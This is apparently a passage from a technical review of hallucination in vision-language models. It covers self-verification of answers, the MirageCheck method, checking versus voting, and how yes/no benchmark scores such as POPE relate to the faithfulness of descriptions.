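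These models also accepted superseded answers. Davidson and colleagues asked them about weekly places on the Billboard Hot 100, the American song chart. The models rejected a wrong song less often if it had held the same place in a nearby week than if it was another song from the top ten. The effect was strongest one week away and faded by five weeks. Songs from nearby weeks are closer to being right than random ones, so the result may partly reflect that these false claims are harder to spot, like those in POPE's adversarial set.

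### The opposite pattern

In *The Generative AI Paradox* (2024), Peter West, Ximing Lu and colleagues reported that the language models and image generators of 2023 often equalled or beat people at producing text and images but did worse than people at judging them. In one test, a model had to pick the right output from several candidates, and in another it answered questions about something it had produced. They proposed that a model can learn to create things without the understanding that a human creator would need.

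The older study compared models with people. People usually find it easier to judge a good answer than to write one, so a model that writes better than people but judges worse than they do is unusual. Its judgements may still be at least as accurate as its own outputs, and a reversed gap would require them to be less accurate. The older result and the newer ones can therefore both be right.

Davidson and colleagues say that West and colleagues studied a different class of task, and they leave open why the gaps point in different directions. In most of the evidence since then, models verify facts better than they produce them. A notable exception is a 2025 study by Yuda Song and colleagues, which found no gap for Qwen-2 models on Natural Questions, a collection of questions that people had typed into a search engine. Davidson and colleagues answer that these facts are so common in training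 data that the models had already learned both to state and to check them. That may be so, but the explanation is hard to test on real facts because it fits either result. A gap can be put down to the model having seen the fact a moderate number of times, and the lack of one to its having seen the fact very often or hardly ever. Only the experiments with invented facts control how often the model sees each fact.

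West and colleagues' second test, which asked models about their own output, resembles checking a description more closely than the first. LLaVA-1.5 showed a similar combination of skills. The captions were largely accurate, but the model confirmed most of the false objects in them.

### When the picture stays in view

People recalling a list can no longer see it, but a vision-language model can draw on the image for every word it writes, so it does not have to remember the image over a delay.

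People and vision-language models also differ in how they encode the material. Tulving and Thomson's result depends on people taking in "water" differently beside "whisky" than they would have beside "lake". LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder processes the image without the prompt, so the language model receives the same image data whether it has to describe the image or answer a question. In models like this, any difference between the two tasks must arise later, in how the language model uses that data. InstructBLIP's connecting network takes the instruction into account, so its language model can receive different information for each task.

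The search step carries over best to models. "Is there a clock?" specifies what to look for, while "Describe this image in detail" leaves the model to choose what to mention. The model may leave out a small clock on a shelf that it would confirm if asked. That would be a failure to find, as in recall, and it makes the description less complete but no less faithful.

A model may write "dining table" loosely for a coffee table and then, when asked, deny that there is a dining table because the question leads it to use the phrase more strictly. A researcher would count this as a hallucination that the model caught, but the model may have seen the same piece of furniture both times and only used the phrase differently.

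Some parts of a description come from memory, such as the name of the Louvre in a description of a photograph. Davidson and colleagues' results apply directly to these parts, so a model may be able to confirm the name before it can supply it. But a wrong name for a building is an error of factuality, not of faithfulness. However much text about tables a model has been trained on, it still needs the image to determine whether there is a table in the room.

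The largest difference is in what the experiments count. Studies of recall mostly count the words that people fail to produce. Similarly, Davidson and colleagues count a fact as missing whether the model answers wrongly or declines to answer. GPT 5.4 Nano produced none of the facts correctly, but it mostly refused to answer for the more obscure ones, whereas no model refused a yes/no question. A refusal is a failure of recall, but it contains no false statement. In AMBER's terms, these studies measure something closer to coverage than to hallucination. A model could therefore have a very wide gap between checking and producing even if everything it wrote was true.

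## The view that a model repeats its own mistakes when it checks them

Solving $x^3 - 2x = 21$ takes some work, but the answer $x = 3$ is easy to check by substitution, since 27 − 6 = 21. The substitution uses none of the steps that led to the answer, so a mistake in those steps can't affect the check. Claims about images can rarely be checked so independently. To check whether a living room contains a dining table, a model has to look for the table in the same image, with the same encoder and the same notion of what dining tables look like. If it wrote "dining table" because it mistook a desk for one, it will probably make the same mistake when it checks.

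In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues make this argument about images in general. They point out that a proposed answer gives the model a hypothesis but not the evidence to test it. The argument applies to errors in how a model reads the image, not to errors caused by the surrounding text.

### How models judge their own wrong answers

Jin and colleagues tested six small open models, three for general use and three trained for medicine, on questions from five collections of medical images. Each model first answered a question about an image. In a new conversation, the same model saw the image, the question and the answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. A separate language model, which saw no images, graded the answers against the reference answers. A human expert agreed with its grades in 98 of 100 cases.

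On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. They accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones in 27 of the 30 combinations of model and collection. The paper gives each model's false-acceptance rate and its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of right answers accepted and the share of wrong answers rejected. The other columns in this table are calculated from those two figures:

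| Model | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers accepted | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 46% | 64% | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 56% | 70% | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Lingshu-7B | 67% | 80% | 0.4 | −0.6 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 77% | 83% | 0.2 | −0.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 87% | 93% | 0.4 | −1.3 |
| HuatuoGPT-Vision-7B | 92% | 97% | 0.5 | −1.7 |

All six models were very poor at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Even a sensitivity ($d'$) of 0.5 gives only 60% accuracy on a balanced test with the best threshold for accepting answers. The models differed far more in this threshold, or criterion, than in sensitivity. HuatuoGPT-Vision accepted twice as many wrong answers as Phi-4 because it accepted nearly everything. A high false-acceptance rate is therefore weak evidence that a model repeats its mistakes. Jin and colleagues also report that the odds of a mistaken verdict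 were 56 times higher for wrong answers than for right ones, but any judge that strongly favours "yes" will produce a ratio like that.

Models are also lenient with work that isn't their own. Andrade, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Think in Two Steps*, had models judge whether software agents had completed tasks such as putting the cheapest opaque phone case in a shopping cart. Most of the judges were different models from those that ran the agents. GPT-5 recognised 78% of the failures and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only 34%, and every judge erred in the agents' favour more often than against them. To show that a model is especially lenient with its own mistakes, researchers therefore have to compare how it treats its own and others' mistakes.

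### Their own errors and other models' errors

Jin and colleagues made this comparison by having each of the six models judge all 20,394 wrong answers that the six had produced, for a total of 122,364 judgements. The judges were not told which model had written an answer, and because all the answers were wrong, every acceptance was a mistake.

Simply comparing the acceptance rates for own and other errors could mislead. A lenient judge accepts most errors from any source, and a model that writes plausible errors will get them past most judges. The researchers therefore fitted a logistic regression to the probability $p$ that a judge accepts a wrong answer. Leaving out the terms that allow for repeated questions and answers, it is

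$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a_{\text{judge}} + b_{\text{writer}} + g_{\text{collection}} + s_{\text{judge}}\,[\text{judge} = \text{writer}]$$

The bracket equals 1 when a model judges its own answer and 0 otherwise. The term $a$ captures each judge's leniency and $b$ the plausibility of each writer's errors, so $s$ measures any additional effect of the judge and writer being the same model. The odds ratio is $e^s$, and a value above 1 means that the model is biased towards accepting its own errors.

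The ratio was above 1 for all six models, ranging from 2.32 for Lingshu to 8.53 for MedGemma. If a model accepts 60% of comparable errors by others, it accepts 78% of its own at a ratio of 2.32 and 93% at a ratio of 8.53. This is the best evidence for the view, because neither general leniency nor the plausibility of the errors can explain it.

A model might favor its own answers whether they are right or wrong. To test this, Jin and colleagues had all six models judge 1,200 answers, half of them right. On average, a model accepted its own wrong answers 17.6 percentage points more often than other models' wrong answers, and its own right answers 10.5 points more often than other models' right ones. The researchers conclude from the 7.1-point difference that a general preference can't fully explain the effect. But most of that difference comes from Gemma-4, for which it was 26 points. The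 average for the other five was 3.3 points, and when the researchers expressed the differences as odds ratios, none of the six was statistically significant.

The view predicts that a model will favour its own right answers as well as its wrong ones, since in both cases it looks at the image twice and reaches the same conclusion. The preference could also arise because models recognise something in the way they phrase an answer, which would be a bigger problem for the view. The prompts asked for concise answers, which leaves little room for style, but the researchers acknowledge that style may contribute. Having another model reword each answer before the check would help to show whether it does.

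### Looking again and solving again

If a check fails because the model relies too little on the image, making it rely more on the image should help. Jin and colleagues first tested how much the verdicts depended on the image by replacing it with the most similar other image from the same collection, usually one paired with the same type of question. After the swap, 66.4% of the false acceptances and 70.4% of the correct ones remained. An acceptance that remains after the swap is therefore only slightly more likely to be correct than one that doesn't. It is hard to conclude more from this result, because a similar scan may show the same disease, in which case the model is right to give the same verdict.

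They also used existing labels to show the model where to look, either by marking the relevant region on the image or by cropping the image to it. Across 194 pairs of a model and a question, marking the region lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 8 points and of right answers by 6. Cropping lowered the acceptance of wrong answers by 14 points and of right answers by 24. Neither change reliably improved the models' ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, although with only 42 images the test could easily have missed a modest gain.

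Another possible cause is that seeing the proposed answer makes the model agree with it. The researchers removed the answer and had the model solve the problem again in a new conversation. In 79.0% of the cases where the first answer had been wrong, the second was the same or compatible with the same error. When they scored the second answers separately, only 8.3% were correct. The errors are clearly stable rather than random, but the result doesn't show what causes them, because a model usually gives similar answers to the same question about the same image.

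A smaller experiment suggests that poor perception is only part of the problem. Five models looked at 40 images, each with one labelled structure, and judged claims about whether its centre lay in the left or right half, or the upper or lower half. They gave a correct verdict in 48% of attempts without help, 57% when the prompt included the coordinate that settled the question, and 44% when it included the other coordinate, which was true but irrelevant. Some responses contained no usable verdict, but even among those that did, accuracy with the deciding coordinate was only 60%. A model that is given a structure's horizontal position doesn't need to see the structure to know whether it is in the left or right half. These models often failed to draw such conclusions, which is a different fault from misreading the image twice.

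### A test that can refute the answer

Jin and colleagues had more success with a check that replaced the original question with a narrower one. When a model had accepted an answer but gave a different one when it solved the problem again, the researchers identified the smallest visible difference between the two answers. The model then looked for that difference in the image without seeing either answer, and a fixed rule turned its report into a verdict.

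This procedure revoked 23.9% of the false acceptances (2,809 answers) and 12.1% of the correct ones (1,064 answers). These figures imply that about 57% of the accepted answers were wrong before the check and 54% afterwards. The check was selective in 25 of the 30 combinations of model and collection, but the answers it left were still too unreliable to trust. One reason is that it depends on the model giving two different answers, and the model does not do this for most errors.

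The researchers developed the idea into a method called MirageCheck, which they apply only to answers that the model has accepted. Suppose a model says that a scan shows two lesions. The same model then carries out four steps, each in a new conversation:

1. It answers the original question again without seeing its first answer. Say it now answers "three".
2. In the step called Contrast, it sees both answers but not the image, and writes a neutral question that would distinguish them, such as "How many separate bright areas are there?"
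3. In Measure, it sees the image and this question but neither answer, and records what it observes.
4. In Bind, it sees the recorded observation and the two answers in random order, without the image and without knowing which answer came first. It chooses the answer that the observation supports.

The acceptance stands only if Bind selects the original answer. The second answer determines what the model looks for, but doesn't itself count against the original. Keeping the answers out of Measure seems to reduce false acceptance, which rose by 3 points when the model could see them at that stage.

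MirageCheck lowered the average false-acceptance rate from 71% to 45%, or to 40% according to another of the paper's tables. It also lowered the share of right answers accepted from 81% to 64%. In signal detection terms, the average $d'$ across the six models rose from about 0.4 to 0.5, while the average criterion moved from −0.8 to −0.1. Most of the drop in false acceptance therefore came from greater strictness. The researchers tried to rule this out by revoking the same number of acceptances at random, which gave worse results than MirageCheck. But a judge that only became stricter would also beat random revocation, because it would first revoke the acceptances with the least evidence.

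The gain in sensitivity varied across questions. On PMC-VQA, one of the five collections, $d'$ rose from 0.45 to 0.73. On MedXpert-QA, which has expert-level questions, MirageCheck's balanced accuracy of 51.8% was no better than the ordinary check's, and both were close to guessing. A narrower question helps only if the model can answer it. The method also needs about nine model calls per answer.

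Jin and colleagues then used the checks to guide corrections. A model answered a question, judged its answer and received the verdict and explanation as feedback for the next attempt, for up to five turns. Across 6,000 answers, accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6% with ordinary checks. In each of the five collections, the models corrected at most 5.9% of the answers that had started out wrong, and 88% of those answers received at least one false acceptance. MirageCheck cut that share to 43%, but accuracy ended at 41.3%, about where it had started. Better checks prevented the loss that bad feedback had caused but did little to raise accuracy above its starting level, since these models seldom found the right answer on a second attempt.

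### Checking compared with voting

A model's checks can also be compared with majority voting, which involves no checking. The model answers the same question several times, and the most common answer wins. If checking is easier than answering, a model that reads its own attempts and picks the best one should do better than a vote. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Aha Moment Revisited* on problems from GeoQA, a set of geometry problems with diagrams, and MathVista, which mixes diagrams with photographs. They used five models of 2 to 7 billion parameters, all trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length. Such models sometimes stop partway through an answer, write that they have made a mistake and start again (the "aha moment" of the title), but answers containing these interruptions were not consistently more accurate.

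Voting was more accurate than having the model pick an answer in 19 of the 20 comparisons, by an average of 7.6 points. In some cases picking was even less accurate than giving a single answer. VLAA-Thinker-3B got 44.2% of the geometry problems right with a single answer, 46.4% by voting over four and 27.5% by picking from four. Wu, Li and colleagues attribute such losses to the model's tendency to solve the problem again instead of choosing among the answers. That is a failure to follow instructions, and it is weak evidence of whether the model could have recognised the right answer. Without the two VLAA-Thinker models, voting's average lead is 4.4 points.

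They also removed the image while the model was choosing. This helped in ten comparisons, hurt in nine and made no difference in one, with an average difference of 0.1 points, so the results don't support the statement in their introduction that models choose better without the image. In individual comparisons, the image changed the result by up to 7 points in either direction. Since the written solutions already describe parts of the image, a model can judge some of them by whether the reasoning is coherent. But a model that used the image well should choose better with it, and on average these models did not.

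The third view also can't account for all of the models' errors, because at least some of them vary from one attempt to the next. On the geometry problems, voting over four answers improved on a single answer for all five models, by 1.8 to 4.5 points. Voting would not help a model that made the same mistake on every attempt.

Other models do better with checks than with votes. In *When to Rethink* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), three models with 2 to 7 billion parameters answered a question, judged the answer with a yes or no, and tried again after a "no". This method beat voting for all three models on all five question sets, one of them medical. It raised average accuracy over a single answer by 2.4 to 3.1 points, while voting raised it by 0.7 to 0.8. The decisions to accept or retry were right 69% to 72% of the time, compared with 55% to 60% if every first answer had been accepted, so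 the checks carried some information about which answers were correct. Judging one answer at a time may be easier for a small model than choosing from a list, which would explain part of the conflict with Wu, Li and colleagues.

The form of the check matters. With one model, changing only the wording of the check raised accuracy on general questions about photographs from 47.2% to 52.4%. Zhu and colleagues also had the model write its own questions to test an answer, and accuracy fell slightly with each question they added. They suggest that such questions can carry over the original mistake, which fits the third view. Vague instructions also work badly. *Can Large Vision-Language Models Correct Semantic Grounding Errors By Themselves?* (2024) reports a test in which LLaVA-1.5 was told only to "carefully review and refine" its answer, and any change counted as a "no". These verdicts were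 right 47% of the time.

Zhu and colleagues then trained the models to judge answers from five angles, using examples with known right answers, and averaged the five probabilities of "yes". The decisions to accept or retry were then right 77% to 80% of the time. So training can fix at least part of this kind of poor checking, if someone supplies the correct answers.

### Errors in ordinary captions

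Medical images are an unusually hard case. When Jin and colleagues tested five models on samples of medical and general images, false acceptance was 22 to 34 points lower on the general images. Reading a scan takes knowledge that a small model may lack both when it answers and when it checks, whereas most models can recognise a table. Even so, LLaVA-1.5 caught only about 39% of the false objects in its captions of everyday photographs.

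*HalDec-Bench* (Saito, Shinoda and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study of everyday images that also covers much stronger models. It collected captions from ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and had people mark each sentence as correct or incorrect. With some captions for computer-generated images included, the dataset has 104,000 sentences, of which 16,800 are incorrect. Many of the errors are small, such as a wrong count or a bird facing the wrong way. Other models saw each sentence with its image and scored its correctness from 0 to 100. The measure is the AUC, so a scoring model's general leniency doesn't affect its result.

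Gemini 3 Pro was the best detector, with an average AUC of 80%, followed by GPT-5 with 78%. On its own captions, Gemini scored only 54%, barely better than guessing, but all 21 detectors scored between 50% and 62% on those captions. Saito and colleagues take results like this as a sign that detectors struggle with their own errors, but Gemini's score alone doesn't show that.

Comparing models that both wrote captions and judged them avoids the problem. The main results include six such models: GPT-5, GPT-4o, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama-4, LLaVA-NeXT and Qwen-2. If each judges the captions of all six, every model appears equally often as writer and as judge, so differences in judging skill and caption difficulty cancel out. The average AUC, calculated from the published table, is 59% when models judge their own captions and 67% when they judge one another's. Without the two weakest judges, LLaVA-NeXT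 and Qwen-2, the gap is still 7 to 8 points. The dependence on a model's own errors that Jin and colleagues found in small medical models therefore seems to extend to large models and everyday images, though it isn't uniform. GPT-5 reached 70% on its own captions, more than almost any other detector did on them.

Saito and colleagues also found one reason why a model might write an error and then accept it. Llama-4 assigned higher probability to the incorrect sentences than to the correct ones, even when the sentences were paired with random images. The errors tend to be what one would expect to read in a caption, and the same bias towards them is present when the model checks its work. This can't be the whole explanation, because Llama-4 was still good at finding errors in weaker models' captions.

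It is also easier to tell that a sentence is wrong than to identify the error. When Saito and colleagues told models that a sentence contained an error and asked them to mark the wrong words, the best model tested on this task, the larger Llama-4, had an average precision of 24%. Gao, Hashimoto and Saito (2026) similarly report in *GAVEL* that even strong commercial models struggle when they must detect a caption error, explain it and locate it in the image, and that training on human annotations improves the explanations and locations.

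Better models make fewer errors, but those errors are harder to detect. Annotators found errors in 26.6% of the sentences by ShareGPT, an open captioning model from 2023, and in 6.5% of those by GPT-5. When GPT-5 checked the captions for errors, its AUC was 85% on ShareGPT's and 70% on its own.

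## Do yes/no scores rank models by the faithfulness of their descriptions?

The three views differ on whether models that do well on yes/no questions should also write more faithful descriptions. If a model misreads an image in the same way whether it is answering a question or writing a description, the models that misread most should do badly on both tests, and the two rankings should agree. If recognising and producing are separate abilities, the rankings need not agree. If errors come mainly from the surrounding text, two models could read images equally well and still differ in how many errors their own text causes.

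Researchers usually measure agreement between rankings with Spearman's rank correlation. If $D_i$ is the difference between a model's positions in two rankings of $n$ models, then, without ties,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum D_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated ones give a value near 0. In every comparison below, a positive value means models with better yes/no scores also tend to write more faithfully.

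### Eleven early models

Kaul and colleagues made this comparison in 2024 with 11 open models, each built on a language model of about 7 billion parameters. The correlation between scores on POPE and scores on their description test, THRONE, was 0.2. It rose to 0.4 when they replaced POPE with POPE-C, which asks about all 80 COCO classes for each of the 5,000 photographs.

Eleven models are too few to say much. An approximate 95% interval for a correlation $r$ is

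$$\tanh\left(\operatorname{artanh}(r) \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}\right)$$

This range is −0.45 to 0.71 for a correlation of 0.2, and −0.26 to 0.81 for 0.4. The results are compatible with both no relation and a strong one. Both correlations are positive, so they don't support the statement in the paper's abstract that the two forms of hallucination are "often anti-correlated".

Kaul and colleagues also point to three models whose successors generally did better on yes/no questions but worse on descriptions. The main THRONE score fell by only 0.6 points from LLaMA-Adapter v2 to v2.1 and 0.3 from MiniGPT-4 to MiniGPT-v2, but by 9.7 from LLaVA-v1.3 to LLaVA-v1.5. On Objects365, a second image collection that none of the models had trained on, no successor did worse, and LLaVA-v1.5 beat its predecessor by 2.5 points.

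LLaVA-v1.5 came ninth of 11 on COCO and second on Objects365. The paper reports a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two collections after leaving out one model as an outlier. With all 11 models, the correlation calculated from the published scores is 0.70. So how models rank on the faithfulness of their descriptions depends somewhat on which photographs they describe.

### Whether a leaning towards "yes" explains the mismatch

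LLaVA-v1.3 did badly on POPE largely because it said "yes" to almost everything. If only its criterion held it back, it should have the same rank in sensitivity ($d'$) on both tasks. The published precision and recall allow a rough check against LLaVA-v1.5. For this purpose, a description amounts to 80 answers, with "yes" for each class it mentions and "no" for the rest. If a share $\pi$ of the classes is present, then

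$$FA = H \cdot \frac{1-P}{P} \cdot \frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

Kaul and colleagues don't give $\pi$, so this calculation assumes an average of three of the 80 classes per photograph. The models rank in the same order if the average is 2.5 or 3.5.

| | Precision | Hit rate | $FA$ | $d'$ | $c$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.3, descriptions | 80.5% | 65.2% | 0.6% | 2.9 | +1.1 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, descriptions | 68.1% | 61.0% | 1.1% | 2.6 | +1.0 |
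| LLaVA-v1.3, POPE-C | 7.7% | 99.2% | 46% | 2.5 | −1.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5, POPE-C | 58.7% | 85.7% | 2.3% | 3.1 | +0.5 |

LLaVA-v1.3 is the more sensitive of the two models when writing descriptions but the less sensitive when answering yes/no questions, so a difference in criterion doesn't seem to fully explain why the order reverses.

The models' ranking by descriptions is more certain than their ranking by yes/no scores. In its descriptions, LLaVA-v1.3 mentioned more of the objects that were present and fewer that were absent than LLaVA-v1.5 did, so it ranks higher under any reasonable assumption about the spread of the evidence. On POPE-C, LLaVA-v1.3 had more hits but also far more false alarms, so the ranking depends on how one trades them off. The table assumes equal spreads, or an ROC slope of 1. LLaVA-v1.5 stays ahead on POPE-C only if the slope is above about 0.71. On POPE, where its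 $d'$ is 2.2 and LLaVA-v1.3's is 1.6, it stays ahead down to a slope of about 0.58. Cacioli measured slopes from 0.52 to 0.84 in language models, so it is likely but not certain that the yes/no scores reverse the ranking by descriptions.

Other features of the data make these figures rough. If a model's description leaves out a fork, the calculation counts the omission as a "no", even though the model hasn't denied that there is one. THRONE also discards split votes. LLaVA-v1.3's $d'$ for descriptions stays at 2.9 if a simple majority is accepted instead, but the paper has no such figure for LLaVA-v1.5. The tests may also average their results differently. The retrained LLaVA-v1.3 accepted 82.5% of true claims on POPE and only 50.4% on POPE-C, which is hard to explain if both percentages are simple averages over questions.

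Kaul and colleagues also scored the descriptions on images and objects selected the way POPE selects them, which makes the claims in the two tasks more alike. If half of those claims are true, as in POPE, $d'$ for descriptions is 1.6 for LLaVA-v1.3 and 1.4 for LLaVA-v1.5. The older model's lead shrinks by more than half, so some of the disagreement between the rankings comes from testing different claims rather than from the difference between describing and answering.

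### Twenty-six models in 2025

A larger set of results has since become available. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *REVAL*, tested 26 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on POPE and two tests with free-text answers. OpenCHAIR measures the share of objects in a description that are hallucinated, without limiting them to a fixed list of classes. HQH asks open questions about particular things in an image, such as how many of an object there are or what colour it is, and measures how often the answers contain a hallucination. Zhang and colleagues don't report correlations, but their scores give these:

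| Tests compared | Rank correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| POPE and OpenCHAIR | 0.14 | −0.26 to 0.50 |
| POPE and HQH | 0.87 | 0.72 to 0.94 |
| OpenCHAIR and HQH | −0.10 | −0.47 to 0.30 |

POPE ranks the models in nearly the same order as HQH, although HQH's answers are free text. Some of this agreement comes from a group of weak models that do poorly on both, but the correlation is still 0.71 among the 19 models that scored above 79% on POPE. For the same 19, the correlation between POPE and OpenCHAIR is 0.29. Yes/no scores seem to be a good guide to how truthfully a model answers questions about a particular thing, but a much poorer guide to how truthfully it describes an image when the prompt doesn't specify what to mention.

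GLM-4V-9B shows the contrast most clearly. It had the best scores of all 26 models on POPE and HQH but the worst on OpenCHAIR, where 60% of the objects it mentioned counted as hallucinated. *Measuring the Measurers* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced HQH, also scored the part of each response that answered the question separately from anything the model added. GLM-4V-9B had the second-lowest error rate of 30 models on the answer itself, but the fifth-highest number of false additional claims.

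At the other extreme, BLIP2-Flan-T5-XL scored only 77% on POPE but had the best OpenCHAIR score, with 26% of the objects it mentioned hallucinated. Zhang and colleagues attributed this to its concise descriptions. Without the table's three BLIP-2 models, the correlation between POPE and OpenCHAIR rises from 0.14 to 0.42, with an interval from 0.01 to 0.71. Kaul and colleagues had excluded BLIP-2 from THRONE because its typical response was 31 characters long, compared with 525 for InstructBLIP.

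OpenCHAIR is also a doubtful measure of faithfulness. Yan and colleagues had people check samples of model responses for hallucinations and compared the results with each test's automatic scores. The correlation was 0.96 for POPE but 0.68 for OpenCHAIR, the lowest of the seven tests they examined. In about a quarter of the OpenCHAIR samples, the reference caption contained an error or left out a key object. OpenCHAIR may mark down a model for correctly mentioning something the reference leaves out, which hurts models that write in detail.

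### The length of the description

*Toward a Stable, Fair, and Comprehensive Evaluation of Object Hallucination* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that instructions affect hallucination indirectly, by changing the length of the description. Longer descriptions have higher hallucination rates. The paper's method, LeHaCE, fits a curve of hallucination rate against length for each model and compares models at the same length. It also uses the slope of the curve to measure how quickly a model's hallucination rate rises with length.

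Yan and colleagues' results show how much this can matter. They ran OpenCHAIR with the prompt "Describe the image." and again with "Provide a description of the image." The third column below gives the value at 50 words on a straight line through each model's two results, which is a crude version of Wei and colleagues' idea. The POPE scores come from REVAL.

| Model | Hallucinated objects with each prompt (average words) | Estimate at 50 words | POPE accuracy |
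|---|---|---|---|
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 47.0% (93), 26.5% (11) | 36% | 83.1% |
| InternLM-XComposer-VL-7B | 47.0% (64), 43.3% (26) | 46% | 81.8% |
| InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL | 52.5% (103), 26.1% (10) | 37% | 80.7% |
| Otter | 49.3% (56), 50.6% (64) | 48% | 66.3% |

With the first prompt, InstructBLIP-Flan-T5-XXL looks the least faithful of the four. At a description length of 50 words, it is nearly level with the best, and the four models rank as they do on POPE, except that two models a point apart on POPE swap places. Four models with two results each are too few to establish a correlation or the shape of a curve. But differences in length could easily explain much of why the relation in the larger table is weak.

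The same problem affects results that seem to show agreement. In *Evaluating Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models based on Context-Aware Object Similarities* (2025), InstructBLIP came first among the tested models on both CHAIR and POPE. But a small change of prompt can cut its descriptions from about 100 words to 10, so its lead on CHAIR means little unless the models' descriptions were similar in length.

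Controlling for length changes what the comparison measures. Someone who plans to use a model with its default prompt cares how many false statements it makes at its default length. A comparison at equal length better shows whether the abilities behind the two scores are related.

Wording affects yes/no tests as well. Yan and colleagues gave 20 models POPE's questions in both their original form and a negated form that reversed the right answers. Scores on the two forms had a correlation of only 0.36. Qwen-VL-7B scored 79% on the original questions but 50% on the negated ones, answering "yes" to only 2% of them. The correlation between scores from the two OpenCHAIR prompts was 0.55.

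Unreliable scores make a real relation look weaker. If two tests have reliabilities $r_1$ and $r_2$, a true correlation $\rho$ shows up as roughly

$$\rho\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

With reliabilities of 0.36 for POPE and 0.55 for OpenCHAIR, even a perfect correlation would appear as about 0.44. POPE's figure seems too low, though. If its usual wording were that unreliable, its correlation with HQH could hardly exceed 0.6, but the observed correlation was 0.87. Negation probably adds a difficulty that the ordinary questions lack. OpenCHAIR's figure is harder to dismiss, and it alone would reduce a perfect correlation to about 0.74.

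### Wrong labels and scores near the ceiling

Recent models score so close together on POPE that their order is partly due to chance. *To See or To Please* tested each model on 600 questions, so an accuracy of 86% has a margin of error of nearly three points either way, enough to reorder its top six models.

More questions would reduce this uncertainty, but they wouldn't correct the labels. Neuhaus and Hein published average F1 scores for 17 models before and after their relabelling, and the rank correlation between the two sets is 0.0. InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second and PaliGemma2-3B from fourteenth to fourth, while InternVL2.5-8B-MPO fell from fifth to fifteenth. If correcting the labels of the same questions can change the ranking this much, a weak correlation between the original F1 scores and a description test is no evidence that the underlying abilities are unrelated.

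Most of the wrong labels mark an absent object as present, so they penalise a model for correctly answering "no" and reward one that answers "yes" too readily. All 17 models had F1 scores between 85.7 and 90.1 on the original labels, close enough for these errors to decide the order. Neuhaus and Hein note that the rankings by precision and by recall stayed roughly the same and followed how often each model answered "yes".

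The models' ranking by sensitivity ($d'$) is more stable. The published counts give a rank correlation of about 0.6 between $d'$ before and after relabelling. The correlation is imperfect partly because some corrected hit rates are so close to 100% that a handful of answers can change $d'$ noticeably. InternVL2.5-26B-MPO, for example, missed on average fewer than three of 1,180 present objects.

Newer models score further below the maximum on AMBER, which tests both tasks on the same images. *SAVAA* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce hallucinations, includes AMBER results for three of these models without that method. The $d'$ column is again calculated from the published scores.

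| Model | Yes/no F1 | $d'$ | Mentioned objects that are false | Descriptions with a hallucination | Annotated objects covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 88.7 | 2.0 | 7.8% | 49.2% | 63.9% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 90.5 | 2.3 | 7.5% | 62.2% | 74.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 91.7 | 2.4 | 7.7% | 59.2% | 73.6% |

The two newer models, InternVL3.5 and Qwen3-VL, answer yes/no questions better than LLaVA-NeXT and mention more of what is in the picture. The share of mentioned objects that are not in the picture is about the same as for LLaVA-NeXT, but because the newer models mention more objects, more of their descriptions contain at least one error. How well yes/no scores predict faithfulness here depends on whether it is measured by errors per object, errors per description or completeness.

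The pattern also holds for the older LLaVA-1.5. Its yes/no F1 on AMBER was 74.7, and its published average implies that 7.7% of the objects it mentioned were false, the same share as for Qwen3-VL. Comparisons between papers are approximate because researchers allow descriptions of different lengths. *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026), for example, limits them to 128 tokens.

### Whether the scores move together

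Comparing models with each other mixes up many differences in size, data and design. Changing one model and testing it again avoids this. Kaul and colleagues gave LLaVA-v1.5 the same object-listing training as LLaVA-v1.3, then tested it with and without having it list objects first:

| LLaVA-v1.5 | Description precision | Description recall | POPE F1 | POPE $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 56.4% | 86.1 | 2.2 |
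| Retrained, no list when tested | 79.3% | 76.1% | 84.8 | 2.0 |
| Retrained, list when tested | 86.1% | 77.0% | 86.7 | 2.3 |

Without the list, the descriptions became much more accurate and more complete, while the yes/no answers got slightly worse. $d'$, calculated from the published precision and recall, also fell a little, so a bias towards "yes" can't explain the worse answers. The training used labels for COCO's object classes, which may have taught the model to name exactly the objects THRONE tests for. That could explain much of the rise in recall, but less easily the rise in precision.

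*SAVAA* also changed the faithfulness of descriptions but not the yes/no scores, and it did so without retraining the model. The method strengthens the model's attention to the image as it writes. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it lowered the share of descriptions with a hallucination from 59.2% to 51.3%, with a small loss of coverage, while all four yes/no scores stayed the same to two decimal places. The method adjusts attention step by step, so it may have had no chance to affect a one-word answer.

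Other changes have improved both scores. Han and colleagues' training on contradictions did so for LLaVA-1.5, although most of the measurable yes/no gain was a change of criterion. In *Adversarial Orthogonal Disentanglement for LVLM Hallucination Mitigation*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in a model's activations that distinguishes its wrong answers from its right ones, then steered the model away from it. This raised POPE accuracy by 6.4% and AMBER results by 6.0%, averaged over three models.

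The AMBER gain may have little to do with descriptions. If it refers to the overall AMBER Score, which averages the description and yes/no halves, much of it must come from the yes/no half, because a model with 8% false objects in its descriptions would gain only four points by eliminating them all. Cheng and colleagues also learned a separate direction for each hallucination benchmark from 80% of its items, so gains on two benchmarks don't show that one adjustment improved both.

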